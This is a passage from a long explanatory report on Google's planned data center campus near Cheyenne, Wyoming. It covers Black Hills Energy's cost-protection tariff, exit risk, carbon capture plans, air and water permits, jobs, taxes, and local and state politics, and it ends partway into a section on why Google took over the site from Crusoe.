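If Google pays a large share of the common network's cost, other customers could face much higher bills if it leaves. Suppose the network costs $50 million a year and the utility expands it for Google, raising the cost to $70 million. With Google paying 80%, everyone else pays $14 million. If Google left, the others would owe the whole $70 million, which is $20 million more than if it had never come.

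The utility therefore proposed to make large customers commit in advance. Each would give a ten-year forecast of its demand, which it could raise but not lower. A customer that forecast 1.8 GW and used only 1 GW would still pay for 1.8 GW. Each customer would also have to post collateral, and would pay a fee if it left. The utility would begin earning a return while the lines were still being built.

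Google is paying about $20.5 million for the first piece of equipment, the new Black Hills substation that connects the campus to the grid. Federal rules already keep this kind of spending out of the rates that other power companies pay to use Black Hills' lines. In the first year of that exclusion, Black Hills removed $78.8 million of equipment from the rate calculation.

Most of the companies with money at stake in the request have become involved in the case. Microsoft told the commission that it already has data centers in Cheyenne and that the charge would affect what it pays. It is probably concerned about how the large customers would divide costs, since a rule that protects households could still leave Microsoft paying for lines that mainly serve Google. Google joined the case in August, as did Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker, and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel. The latter two had taken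 part in the 2016 case and hired consultants for this one. As industrial customers, they could pay more if some of the large-load group's costs were shifted to other customers.

The consumer advocate was reviewing the proposal. As of August, according to measuredai, none of these parties had said whether it supported or opposed the charge. Howland reports that Microsoft has since signed new data center deals with the utility, so the proposed charge evidently didn't deter it.

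Black Hills asked the commission to rule by 1 September so that the charge could start on 1 January 2027. It is not clear whether the commission approved the proposal or changed the exit fee or the collateral. The proposed protections will not take effect unless the commission approves them.

### What would happen if Google left

Black Hills' $1.8 billion plant gives an idea of how much money is at risk. The utility had about 41,000 customers in the mid-2010s, and it probably has somewhat more today. Dividing the cost equally among them gives:

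$1.8 billion ÷ 41,000 = about $44,000 per customer

A utility recovers the cost of a plant over many years, with interest, so no customer would get a single bill for $44,000. At 7.5% over 20 years, the payments would be about $177 million a year, or an average of $4,300 per customer. Large businesses would pay more than that and households less. These annual payments would equal nearly 60% of the utility's present revenue.

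Other customers would end up paying for the plant only if Google left without paying, the plant were worth nothing, and regulators let the utility charge everyone else. All three happening together is very unlikely. The 2019 law should prevent regulators from allowing that charge, and Google's contract presumably requires some payment if it leaves. Other data centers are waiting for power in Cheyenne, so one of them might take over the plant, or Black Hills could sell the turbines.

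A partial loss is more plausible. The exit fee and collateral the utility described in June cover transmission, and the companies have not published equivalent terms for the $1.8 billion plant. It is also unclear which Google company signed. Google is developing the campus through a subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings, whose promise may be worth little without a guarantee from its parent. Google and Black Hills may well have settled both points in October.

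Black Hills could lose more on the power it buys from Tallgrass than on the plant it owns. Tallgrass is spending more than $7 billion and will need a steady income to repay its lenders. If Black Hills has promised to buy the output whether or not Google pays, it could owe far more than it can afford. A careful utility would promise to pay Tallgrass only when Google pays, so that Tallgrass would bear the loss if Google stopped paying. The published contract summaries do not show which arrangement Black Hills chose.

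Then there is the end of the contract. Gas plants can run for 35 years or more, but Google's agreements run only through 2048. Suppose the Black Hills plant opens at the start of 2030 and the utility recovers its cost in equal parts over 35 years. By the end of 2048 Google would have paid 19 of them, leaving:

16/35 × $1.8 billion = about $820 million

If Black Hills recovers the plant's cost over the life of the contract instead, none would be left to recover when it ends. Other customers could then get a useful plant cheaply, since the utility expects generators built for large loads to become part of the wider grid, though they could also inherit one they don't need. The recovery period matters almost as much as the exit terms.

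The 2019 law would put any shortfall on Black Hills' shareholders, but customers could still end up paying more. A utility that takes a large loss usually has to pay more to borrow, and it may later ask the commission to include the extra interest in its rates. The commission could refuse, but it would have to weigh protecting customers from the loss against the financial health of the only company that supplies Cheyenne's electricity.

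### Testing Google's pledge

On 5 November Google promised to pay for 100% of the power its Wyoming data center uses. Read narrowly, this is what every customer does. Google made a broader promise for a site in Minnesota, where it said it would "pay all costs associated with our electric service" (Kobor, 2026, *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*). Those costs would include power plants and lines as well as the electricity itself, and the broader promise is the more useful standard for Wyoming.

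Google has so far acted in line with the broader pledge. It advanced hundreds of millions of dollars for generating equipment before it had a long-term contract, it is paying for the substation, and it has to pay AEP even for power it doesn't use. The tariff and the 2019 law would require it to cover most other direct costs even without the pledge. So the pledge adds little legal protection, but there is little reason to think Google would try to avoid paying while the campus is running.

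The pledge is weaker on costs that would remain after Google left, because a promise to pay for the power it uses does not clearly cover a power plant it no longer uses. As Ehsan notes, the pledge also applies only to this site. Google could answer most of the doubts by publishing its exit terms and confirming that its parent company, Alphabet, guarantees them.

Other people would pay some costs that don't appear in Google's account. Data center companies are competing with ordinary utilities for turbines and construction crews, which raises the cost of the 95 MW that Cheyenne's other customers need. Ornelas also told AARP that growing electricity demand and coal plant closures could together push up the price of natural gas, especially during a heat wave or cold snap. Higher gas prices would raise both heating and electricity bills.

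The campus alone would have a small effect on national gas prices. At full load it would burn about 290,000 million Btu of gas a day, roughly 0.3% of U.S. gas use. Ornelas was concerned about the combined demand of many such projects, and neither the tariff nor Google's pledge would compensate customers if that demand raised gas prices.

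## How much would it pollute, and how much carbon dioxide could be captured?

With the campus at full load, its power plants would release about 5.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year without carbon capture. Google has announced that most of the fuel cells' emissions would be captured, which could remove roughly 1.1 to 2.1 million tons a year. The gas turbines would emit more than the fuel cells, and Tallgrass is still studying whether to add capture to the turbines.

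### What the air permit allows

Tallgrass's July 2026 state air permit lists the power hub's potential greenhouse gas emissions as 10.4 million tons a year, according to Measured AI. American air permits use short tons of 2,000 pounds, so this is about 9.4 million metric tons. The figure is in carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes methane and nitrous oxide, weighted by how strongly they warm the climate. For a gas plant, nearly all of the total is carbon dioxide.

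"Potential to emit" is a legal term for the most a plant could release if it ran all year at the highest level its permit allows. It is a poor forecast of actual emissions, especially for a fleet with so many backup machines. Other data center projects have higher limits. The Texas Tribune reports that GW Ranch, a gas-powered project in West Texas, recently received a permit for up to 33 million tons a year, the largest in the country.

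It is unclear whether the reported ceiling of 10.4 million tons includes AEP's fuel cells, which the same permit limits to 900 MW. At typical efficiencies, all 42 turbines on the July permit would emit about 9.2 million short tons if they ran nonstop for a year, and 900 MW of fuel cells would add 3.2 million, for a total of about 12.4 million. The ceiling could cover only the turbines, with an allowance for start-ups, or all the generators, with a limit on how long the small turbines may run.

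The gas supply makes the question less important. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so if Tallgrass's branch pipeline ran full all year, the gas would produce:

419,000 × 365 × 53 kg = about 8.1 million metric tons

The hub therefore couldn't reach its legal ceiling without a bigger pipe, and the campus doesn't need a full one.

| | Gas per day (million Btu) | Carbon dioxide per year (million metric tons) |
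|---|---|---|
| Permit ceiling | | 9.4 |
| Branch pipeline always full | 419,000 | 8.1 |
| Campus at full load | 290,000 | 5.6 |
| Campus at 80% of full load | 232,000 | 4.5 |

The two campus estimates assume that the large turbines and the fuel cells generate nearly all the power. Emissions per megawatt-hour would be higher in the first years, when the small turbines will supply much of it. An average Google building, drawing 450 MW, would cause about 2.1 million metric tons of emissions a year if powered by the small turbines and 1.4 million if powered by the large ones. Black Hills' own gas plant could also raise the total if it is less efficient than Tallgrass's large units and runs often.

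At full load, the campus would add about a tenth to the carbon dioxide from Wyoming's energy use, which was roughly 55 million metric tons a year in the early 2020s, according to the US Energy Information Administration. That total is already high because Wyoming burns coal to make electricity for other states. The campus would emit about half as much as the 11.5 million metric tons Google reported for 2024, counting the emissions that its climate target covers.

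### Air quality near the site

Carbon dioxide does its harm globally, while nitrogen dioxide and fine particles affect the people who live nearby. Nitrogen dioxide forms when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine, and it irritates the lungs and aggravates asthma. Fine particles (PM2.5) are small enough to pass deep into the lungs, and they contribute to heart disease. Fuel cells emit very little of either pollutant because they don't burn their gas, so the turbines are the main concern.

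A company that wants to build a major source of pollution where the air meets national standards must go through a federal review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. It has to install the best available controls and show with a computer model that the air will still meet the standards. Measured AI reports that Tallgrass's plants trigger this review for all nine regulated pollutants, and that two of the modeled results are very close to the limit:

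- Fine particles would reach 96% of the annual standard. If that is the standard of 9 micrograms per cubic meter that the Environmental Protection Agency set in 2024, the result is about 8.6.
- Nitrogen dioxide would reach 99.7% of the one-hour standard. The standard is 100 parts per billion, which leaves 0.3 to spare.

The nitrogen dioxide figure includes pollution from other sources as well as Tallgrass's turbines. The neighbors' air should usually be cleaner than these results suggest, because modelers normally assume that a plant runs at its permitted maximum in unfavorable weather. However, a model can be wrong by much more than 0.3%.

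The narrow margin could be a bigger problem for later applicants. Laramie County has ten planned data center sites, and most data centers keep diesel generators that emit nitrogen oxides. If a new project's pollution reached the same spot, it would have almost no room under the standard. Tallgrass could also have trouble, because its pending amendment replaces 40 small turbines with 54 different ones, and the state will presumably want new results for them.

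The permit requires Tallgrass to set up air monitors around the site within 180 days of startup and run them for at least three years. That is long enough to test compliance with both standards, which use three-year averages. But if the period begins with the first small turbines in 2027, it could end in 2030 or early 2031, before the last data center opens. The state would then need to extend the monitoring to measure pollution around the finished campus.

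### Why capture is easier on fuel cells

How hard it is to capture carbon dioxide depends mostly on what it is mixed with. A gas turbine takes in far more air than it needs to burn its fuel, so its exhaust is mostly nitrogen and only about 4% carbon dioxide. To separate the two, operators pass the exhaust through a tall tower where a liquid solvent absorbs the carbon dioxide, then heat the solvent to release it. The heat comes from steam that could have made electricity. Diverting this steam typically reduces a combined-cycle plant's output by about a tenth, or more than 100 MW for Tallgrass's two large units.

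In a fuel cell, the exhaust on the fuel side of the ceramic is mostly carbon dioxide and steam, so separating the carbon dioxide mostly requires cooling the exhaust until the steam condenses.

1. The operator keeps the exhaust from the fuel side away from the spent air. An ordinary fuel cell system doesn't do this. Some fuel always passes through unused, and the system burns it in the spent air for heat, which mixes the nitrogen back in.
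2. The unused fuel still has to go somewhere. The operator can burn it in pure oxygen or separate it and send it through the cells again.
3. Cooling turns the steam into water, which drains off.
4. Compressors dry the remaining carbon dioxide and squeeze it until it is almost as dense as a liquid, ready for a pipeline.

Compressing the carbon dioxide would use roughly 100 kilowatt-hours per metric ton. For 2 million tons a year, that averages 23 MW, or about 3% of the fuel cells' output.

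AEP has not said which method it will use. In October, Bret Williams noted that the company had published no capture rate, technology or storage arrangement, although it was aiming for near-zero emissions over the plant's life. The fuel cells AEP bought in January may need changes before anyone can collect their exhaust. Capture is not standard on such plants. In Ohio, the City of Hilliard asked AEP and Bloom to add it to 228 fuel cells planned for an Amazon data center, according to the city's *Data Center Fuel Cells FAQs*.

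### From the campus to the wells

The carbon dioxide would go to Tallgrass's Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub, also in Laramie County. The hub's compression station receives carbon dioxide from elsewhere and pushes it to injection wells, so AEP or a partner would have to build the capture equipment at the fuel cells and a pipeline to carry the gas away.

Companies that inject carbon dioxide for permanent storage need a Class VI well permit, which Wyoming issues with federal authorization. Applicants must show that the rock can hold the gas, that a layer above it will keep the gas from rising, and that they can track where the gas goes. In replies to readers, Measured AI described a Class VI file for Tallgrass covering six wells designed for 5.1 million metric tons a year. Both connected suppliers were in Nebraska, and Measured AI had seen no filing for a line from the campus.

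Those replies predate Google's announcement, and one reader disputed them. A rancher who lives across from the compression station wrote that contractors and employees had talked about taking carbon dioxide from the data center's power plant, and that Tallgrass was expanding the station to supply new wells north of Interstate 80. The account is secondhand, but Google's announcement has since supported the claim about the power plant. The rancher also complained that the station had never gone through a permit process. Measured AI's list of six state air-quality actions since June 2024 suggests that the station had at least some oversight.

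The existing storage design has room for the carbon dioxide from the fuel cells, which would use up to about 40% of its capacity. Capturing 90% of the whole campus's emissions would use all 5.1 million tons of capacity and leave no room for carbon dioxide from Nebraska, so capturing the turbines' emissions would probably require more wells.

### What Google has committed to

The companies' promises about capture have changed since 2025. Crusoe and Tallgrass first said the sequestration hub would provide "long-term carbon capture solutions" for the gas turbines, according to Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center*. By January 2026, Crusoe's Matt Field was telling the county commissioners only about a potential pathway to future storage. The November plan is firmer, but it applies to the fuel cells, which were not part of the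 original promise.

| Power source | Capture plan | Share | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP's fuel cells | Storage at Tallgrass's hub | "Most" emissions | Not published |
| Tallgrass's turbines | Engineering study | None promised | None |
| Black Hills' gas plant | None announced | None | None |

Ehsan gives the clearest account of these terms. Some headlines and summaries were broader. *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026) carried a line saying that Google "promises to capture carbon dioxide emissions", which a reader could take to mean all of them. *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project* (Udinmwen, 2026) appeared with a summary saying that Google was pushing carbon capture to 1 GW. That probably refers to Google's projects in all states, since the 702 MW in Wyoming and a 400 MW plant in Illinois add up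 to 1.1 GW.

Carbon capture has no start date, but AEP plans to have all the fuel cells running by the end of 2028, with or without it. They would release about 2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide for each year that capture is delayed. The companies also haven't said which wells would take the gas or who would be responsible for it underground.

A federal tax credit called 45Q gives AEP and Tallgrass a reason to capture and store the carbon dioxide. It is worth up to $85 per metric ton stored, for 12 years, if construction of the capture equipment starts before 2033. A power plant qualifies only if the equipment can capture at least 75% of the generating unit's emissions, so if the companies want the credit, "most" should mean at least three-quarters. The credit would be worth roughly $145 million to $175 million a year. However, federal law restricts combining it with the investment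 tax credit that AEP expects for the same fuel cells, and AEP has not explained how it would handle that restriction.

### How much would remain

At full output, 702 MW of fuel cells would emit 1.9 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year when new and about 2.3 million as they age and use more gas. Emissions data from the Ohio plant supports the higher figure. The City of Hilliard puts emissions from that plant, which was to produce about 73 MW, at up to 1.45 million pounds a day. At the same rate per megawatt, the Cheyenne fuel cells would emit 2.3 million metric tons a year.

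The table is based on the higher figure, with the large turbines supplying the rest of the 1.8 GW load. All amounts are in millions of metric tons a year.

| | No capture | 50% of fuel cell emissions | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Large turbines | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total released | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Capturing 90% of the fuel cells' carbon dioxide would still leave more than 60% of the campus's emissions. Capturing 90% from the turbines as well would cut the total to about 0.6 million.

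### The record at other plants

Carbon capture at gas plants has a short record. The best-known American example, at Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day from part of the plant's exhaust between 1991 and 2005 and sold it to industry. AEP's plant would need to capture more than ten times as much. Coal plants have tried capture on a larger scale, with mixed results. Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan began capturing carbon dioxide in 2014 and has often captured less than it was designed to. Petra Nova in Texas captured millions of tons, but its owners relied on selling the carbon dioxide to an oil field and shut it down from 2020 to 2023 after the price of oil fell.

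Fuel cells don't need the solvent towers that have caused some of this trouble, but nobody has captured carbon dioxide from a fuel cell plant this large. Storage has had problems too. In 2024 the agricultural company ADM paused injection at Decatur, Illinois, after a corroded monitoring well let carbon dioxide leak out of the approved rock layer. The leak was thousands of feet below any drinking water.

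More plants may follow. In April, Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026) counted at least five proposed American projects that would capture carbon dioxide from gas plants serving data centers, including ones linked to Google in Illinois and Nebraska. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, told Axios that large technology companies would lead in demonstrating capture. Bloom sells fuel cells to these companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but they can afford early plants that most utilities could not justify to their customers.

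### Google's climate goals and its critics

In 2025, Google agreed to buy most of the power from the gas plant with carbon capture in Illinois. The plant should capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide and start in the early 2030s, according to Gas Processing News' *Google backs U.S. gas power plant with carbon capture* (2025). ESG Today's *Google Adds Gas + Carbon Capture to Data Center Clean Energy Portfolio* describes the agreement as the first of its kind by a corporate buyer. In *Our first carbon capture and storage project*, Google called gas with capture "a critical source of clean firm power", meaning power available at any hour, and hoped its support would make the technology cheaper and more widely available.

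The Wyoming campus falls well short of that standard, because the announced capture would cover only 20% to 37% of its emissions. Without any capture, its electricity would be about as carbon-intensive as the US grid average. Cleanview found that gas had no visible role in Google's data center strategy before 2025, but Crusoe is now building a 933 MW gas plant without carbon capture at a Texas campus where Google will have data centers.

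The Wyoming campus would make two of Google's 2030 goals harder to reach. The first is to run on carbon-free energy at every hour, everywhere it operates. Gas power cannot meet that goal even with 90% capture, because some emissions would remain. The second is to halve its emissions from their 2019 level. Google's 2024 total was 51% above that level, which implies a target of about 3.8 million metric tons for the whole company. At full load, the campus alone would emit more than that without capture, and nearly that much with 90% capture on the fuel cells. Google may still be able to report less, because its accounting method for this target credits purchases of renewable electricity elsewhere. Those purchases can reduce emissions on other grids, but they would not reduce the amount of gas the turbines at Cheyenne burn.

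Johanna Fornberg, a senior researcher at Greenpeace USA, objected to carbon capture at the campus before Google's role was public. She told Inside Climate News that it is "very energy intensive, expensive" and often increases pollution overall, especially compared with replacing gas with clean energy. The energy objection applies more to the turbines than to the fuel cells, where most of the extra electricity goes to compression. She is right that wind and solar would emit less, but they would need a lot of storage or backup to supply 1.8 GW continuously.

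Fornberg also raised the issue of gas leaks, which carbon capture at the power plant does not prevent. At full load the campus would use about 2 million metric tons of gas a year. For every 1% of that gas that leaked between the well and the plant, the methane would warm the climate over a century about as much as 0.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. That is about half of what capturing 50% of the fuel cells' emissions would save.

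Her strongest argument is that capture can justify building gas plants that then run for decades. Google's contracts with Black Hills last through 2048. If Tallgrass's study doesn't lead to capture, the large turbines would emit about 66 million metric tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years at full load.

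## What would it mean for water, jobs, taxes and people near Cheyenne?

Google's data centers should use very little water once they are running, though the campus has permits to pump hundreds of millions of gallons a year. Construction would bring thousands of temporary jobs, and the finished campus would provide more than 100 permanent ones. Taxes would probably be the largest lasting benefit and could exceed $100 million a year when the campus is complete. No data center restriction that American voters approved in November 2026 is known to apply to the site.

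### Water for the data centers

Google's description of its data centers as air-cooled is compatible with Crusoe's description of a closed loop. The liquid that cools the chips flows through pipes to outdoor coolers, where fans blow air across the pipes, and then returns. None of it evaporates, so it can circulate for years. Google promises in its site plan that there will be "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after the first fill, according to measuredai.

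Crusoe said in January that the first fill would take as much water as 20 households use in a year, and that annual use after that would be less than three households'. Those figures were for each data center building, according to measuredai's account of the hearing. An American household uses about 110,000 gallons a year, so Google's four buildings would need about 9 million gallons to fill and less than 1.4 million a year after that. Operators also have to replace the liquid occasionally, which Microsoft does about every five years at its Cheyenne data centers, according to *As Data Centers Boom, Wyomingites Want To Know Where The Water’s Coming* (Jean, 2026). On that schedule, refilling would add an average of less than 2 million gallons a year.

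The permits allow far more:

| | Million gallons |
|---|---|
| First fill of four buildings | About 9, once |
| Later use by four buildings | Less than 1.4 a year |
| Limit on the permanent well | 315 a year |
| Limit on the construction well and smaller water rights | About 305 to 330 a year |
| All seven filings with the state | About 620 to 645 a year |

A permit sets the most a company may pump, and companies usually ask for enough to cover their busiest year. They also have a reason to apply early, because Wyoming gives older water rights priority in a shortage. The total is a range because the maximum pumping rates and the annual volumes add up to different amounts.

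Nearly half the total is temporary, because the right to use the construction well ends on 31 December 2030. That well would supply water for work such as mixing concrete and controlling dust. Construction is expected to continue into 2031, so the builders will need an extension or another water source for the final months.

The permanent well may draw from either of two deep aquifers, the Lance Formation or the Fox Hills beneath it, but not both. This rule gives some protection, because a well open to two aquifers can let water move between them. It does not prevent the leak neighbors worry about higher up, where the well passes through the Ogallala. The risk of that leak depends on how well the drillers seal the pipe. State officials told legislators in May that groundwater levels in eastern Wyoming had been falling, particularly over the past five years.

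The permanent well is limited to 967 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot would cover an acre one foot deep). Cheyenne's 13 active data centers together use about 200 acre-feet a year. However, 967 acre-feet would irrigate only about 290 acres of alfalfa, at the rate Mayor Patrick Collins gave the legislators.

### Water for the power plant

The power plant probably explains why the permanent well is so large, since its limit is more than 200 times what the data centers should need in a normal year. The fuel cells need no outside water in normal operation, but the steam from the two large gas turbine units has to be cooled back into water. A plant that does this by evaporation typically loses about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. For 1.16 GW running all year, that would be:

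1,160 MW × 8,760 hours × 200 gallons = about 2.0 billion gallons

This is more than six times the permanent well's limit, so Tallgrass must be planning to cool most of the steam with air. Even an air-cooled plant needs some water for its boilers and for cleaning, and many small turbines spray water into the flame to reduce nitrogen oxides. No published figure shows how much of the well's 315 million gallons would go to the power plant and how much to the data centers.

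State representative Gary Brown gave legislators a much higher estimate in May, saying the campus could use 20 to 30 million gallons a day, including water for generating power. That would be at least 11 times what all the permits allow, but it is about right for a campus of this size that relied on evaporation. Removing 1.8 GW of heat that way would take about 17 million gallons a day, and the large turbine units would need another 5 or 6 million. The campus's water use therefore depends heavily on whether the companies keep their promise to use air cooling.

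Google's water use in Oregon makes residents' caution easier to understand. According to *Thirst for Data*, a University of Colorado report, Google's data centers in one small eastern Oregon town used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the town's consumption. The permanent well at Cheyenne could supply a little over half of what those data centers used.

Wyoming requires a detailed study of available water when an applicant for a state industrial siting permit needs at least 800 acre-feet a year, according to the Wyoming State Engineer's Office. The permanent well exceeds that amount. But data centers in an existing industrial park may not need a siting permit, according to Cheyenne LEADS's *Data Centers in Cheyenne* (2026). The county created the campus's industrial park only in October 2025, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers the campus or the power plant beside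 it.

The owners must file the first annual reports on the production wells by 15 February 2027. measuredai expects the reports to replace the argument over households and permits with actual figures, but they will cover a year when no data center was running. If the first building opens in 2028, the first report covering a working data center will come in early 2029.

Google also promised at its September open house to replenish the local watershed. Companies often do this by paying for river restoration or more efficient irrigation. These projects can save as much water as a data center uses without returning any to the deep aquifer that supplied it.

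### Jobs, housing and roads

Google's announcement in November promised "thousands of jobs", most of which will be in construction. The data centers and the power plant have separate workforces:

| | Workers |
|---|---|
| Data center construction, Crusoe's plan | 5,000 at the peak |
| Data center construction, Google's plan | 2,500 at the peak |
| Power plant construction | 2,740 at the peak, in early 2028 |
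| Permanent jobs | More than 100 |

If both construction projects peaked at the same time, about 5,240 people would be working at the site, equal to about 5% of Laramie County's population. Google halved the data center's peak workforce but cut its floor area by only about a quarter, so it may be spreading the work over more years. Fewer workers would then need housing at once, and those who stay would have steadier employment.

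The estimate of permanent jobs comes from Jean's June article, which appeared before Google published its own plan. The number is small for the money involved, since with 100 permanent workers Google would be spending $170 million per job.

The construction jobs are temporary, but builders can move on to other data centers nearby, which makes the jobs more valuable to the area. Microsoft has been building in Cheyenne for more than 14 years. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, told the city council in May that he and other local workers had been taking jobs in other states until Meta's project "brought all of us home", WyoFile reported. Raymon Williams of Tallgrass has estimated construction wages for the campus at well over $1 billion.

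The developers planned to house construction workers from elsewhere in hotels, rentals and RV parks. They said they would not build a "man camp", the temporary housing common near oil fields. Using existing lodging sends more money to local businesses, but it also makes the workers compete with residents for rentals.

The developers committed $2.9 million to help Cheyenne build affordable housing, or about $550 for each worker at the combined peak. That would pay for perhaps ten modest houses, or help build more if contributed to larger projects. Jean reported the commitment after Crusoe had left, and Google has not said publicly whether it will contribute. The developers also promised new access roads to reduce traffic on existing ones, which would help the neighbors most during construction.

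### How much tax the campus might pay

Williams told the county commissioners that the project would bring "billions of dollars in combined tax revenue over time". Google has since pledged millions in local taxes, according to Udinmwen. Neither company has published a yearly forecast, but tax rates and the project's budget allow a rough estimate.

Property tax would probably be the largest part. Wyoming taxes most business property on 9.5% of its value, and levies around Cheyenne come to roughly 7% of that amount. If the campus were worth the full $17 billion, Google would owe:

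$17 billion × 9.5% × 7% = about $110 million a year

The property tax bill would start much lower because the buildings will open over several years, and it would later fall as the equipment aged. Tallgrass and AEP would also owe property tax on their power plants.

Cheyenne LEADS lists $10.4 million in property tax from existing data centers. About three-quarters of it went to schools and the community college, and about 3% went to the city. The city would receive no property tax from Google's campus, which is outside the city limits, though many of the workers would live in Cheyenne and use its services. Wyoming also shares school money among districts, so local schools would not keep all of their share.

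Sales tax on electricity would bring in more money. Google could spend about $1.26 billion a year on power, and the state's 4% sales tax on that would be about $50 million a year, before any local sales taxes. The state returns a little under a third of its sales tax to local governments, which would be about $16 million. Existing data centers paid a total of about $27 million in sales tax on power from 2018 to 2024. The tax revenue is one reason Collins wants data centers to buy through Black Hills even when they have their own power plants.

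That income is less certain than the property tax. State senator Cale Case told Jean in January that legislators were considering replacing local sales taxes on power with a tax on the revenue of companies that produce or sell electricity. Cities such as Cheyenne could then lose their share.

Together, the two taxes would bring in about $160 million a year with the project at full size, or $2 billion in a little over 12 years. Williams's claim of "billions" is therefore plausible, but only over a long period and if the equipment keeps most of its taxable value.

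Wyoming will give up some revenue in return. It exempts qualifying data center equipment and software from sales tax, including cooling equipment and backup power systems (Wyoming Business Council, 2025). A company can qualify by investing at least $5 million in infrastructure and buying more than $2 million of equipment and software, with further exemptions above $50 million. Google's project is hundreds of times larger. The state gives up $40 million for every $1 billion of exempt equipment, and it could give up more each time Google replaces its chips. The state also offers grants toward data centers' utility costs, which the Business Council puts at only $2.25 million. Neither the city nor the county has a dedicated incentive program for data centers.

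### Which promises are binding

The taxes and the pumping limits have the force of law, while most of the community benefits depend on the companies' goodwill.

| Promise | What stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Limits on pumping | State well permits |
| No regular water use for cooling | Google's site plan; binding if the county makes it a condition of approval |
| Replenishing the watershed | Google's public promise |
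| Property and sales taxes | State law, which legislators can change |
| More than 100 permanent jobs | A forecast |
| $2.9 million for housing | The developers' commitment, on unpublished terms |
| Grants for science and technology education | Google's public promise |

Google has reason to deliver the grants, since they cost little and it will need local goodwill for years. They are likely to be small compared with the taxes. Microsoft, for example, has given about $4.7 million to 56 local projects since 2018.

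### Local opinion

Elected officials near Cheyenne have mostly supported data centers, while public opposition has grown with the number of proposals. City councilman Larry Wolfe estimated in May that about 70 were under discussion, though many may never go ahead. Late that month, after four hours of testimony, the council voted 8-1 against a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Union workers were among those who testified in support of the industry.

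Collins says he tells developers that Cheyenne expects them to "do no harm". He requires data centers that use city water to have closed-loop or similarly efficient cooling, and he would like to sell more water because the city's system needs the income. Google's campus will use its own wells outside the city, so it won't add to that income or be subject to the city's water rules.

Opponents were angrier by September, when the council voted 8-2 to annex 1,260 acres for a different data center. One critic told council members that many residents "have totally, completely given up on you" (Jackson, 2026, *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation*).

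Other critics object to the pace more than to data centers themselves. Brown told legislators in May, "We need to slow down." Anna Kaufman of the Wyoming Outdoor Council, a conservation group, said small towns might lack the resources to judge how such projects would affect them. She added that closed-loop cooling takes more electricity, and that generating that electricity from gas takes water. This concern applies to Google's campus, where the water saved at the data centers has to be weighed against the water used at the power plant.

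### The governor's order

Governor Mark Gordon signed an executive order, "Data Centers the Wyoming Way," on 3 June 2026. He directed state agencies to encourage water-saving cooling, protect wildlife, involve the public in decisions, and keep data centers' costs off other customers' electricity bills. He also told them to attract investment and support projects that help their host communities, as McFarland (2026) reported in *Gordon Orders 'Responsible' Data Center Development In Wyoming*.

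Gordon's order created no new permit and left decisions about where to build with local governments. *Data Centers the Wyoming Way* (2026), by Trinity Consultants, a firm that helps companies get permits, describes the order as a statement of expectations. Gordon signed it five months after the county approved the campus, but it could still influence how agencies handle later requests, such as Tallgrass's pending request to change its air permit. Agencies had 60 days to recommend further policies or laws.

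Governor Gordon argued in a newspaper column that Wyoming could welcome the data center industry and still protect its way of life (Gordon, 2026, *Managing Data Centers to Protect Wyoming Way While Securing Our Economic Future*). Heather Madrid, an opponent, replied that industries had often made Wyoming grand promises and that the data center boom was no different (Madrid, 2026, *Sorry, governor. Opposing data centers doesn’t make us sheep*). Gordon is about to leave office, and his successor could change or withdraw the order.

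### Could anyone still restrict the campus?

Google announced its investment two days after the November elections. Of the 41 ballot measures on data centers nationwide, 40 went against the industry, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by Reuters. The results show that opposition can win votes, but a local measure applies only in the place that adopts it. Even the moratorium that Cheyenne's council rejected would not have covered this campus, which is outside the city.

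Laramie County has more power over the site. Nobody has reported a county vote on Google's revised plan, so the commissioners may still be able to attach conditions. Stopping the project would be much harder, because the land already has the right zoning and the commissioners unanimously approved a larger version.

State legislators could also require more reporting or stricter reviews. Wyoming's constitution favors granting new water rights unless the public interest requires a refusal, and State Engineer Brandon Gebhart told legislators that treating data centers differently from other industries would take a new law. Taking back water rights the state has already granted would probably lead to a lawsuit.

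The most immediate decision is whether to grant Tallgrass and Google's request for exclusive use of 1,700 acres of state land around the campus, potentially for 70 years. The state's top elected officials were due to consider the request on 3 December (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming state land would be closed to public*), but put off the decision that day (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*).

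The area is larger than the industrial park. A 70-year lease would close the land to the people who now use it and would end almost 50 years after Google's power contracts. Refusing the lease would not cancel the county's approvals for the industrial park, but it could force the companies to change any plans they have for the surrounding land.

If the state grants a lease, opponents may find it hard to overturn in court. In November Wyoming's Supreme Court restored a wind project's lease of state trust land, which a lower court had thrown out, according to the Powell Tribune's *Energy project lease on state trust land moves forward* (2026). If the decision on the campus comes after early January, Gordon's successor will have a vote.

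## Why did Google take the site over, and what does that show about smaller developers?

Google has not explained why it took over the site. It most likely did so because it is short of computing capacity and could get power there from 2028 without Crusoe's help. Crusoe was easy to replace because Tallgrass owned the land and had the turbines, while Crusoe had local approvals, a building design and no signed tenant. The evidence that large technology companies are pushing developers aside in general is much weaker, and Crusoe has signed more work since it left Wyoming.

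### What an approved site is worth

A site with permits and a power plan mostly saves the buyer time. A company that starts with bare land has to get zoning and air permits, order generators and negotiate with a utility, and some of those steps can't begin until others are finished.

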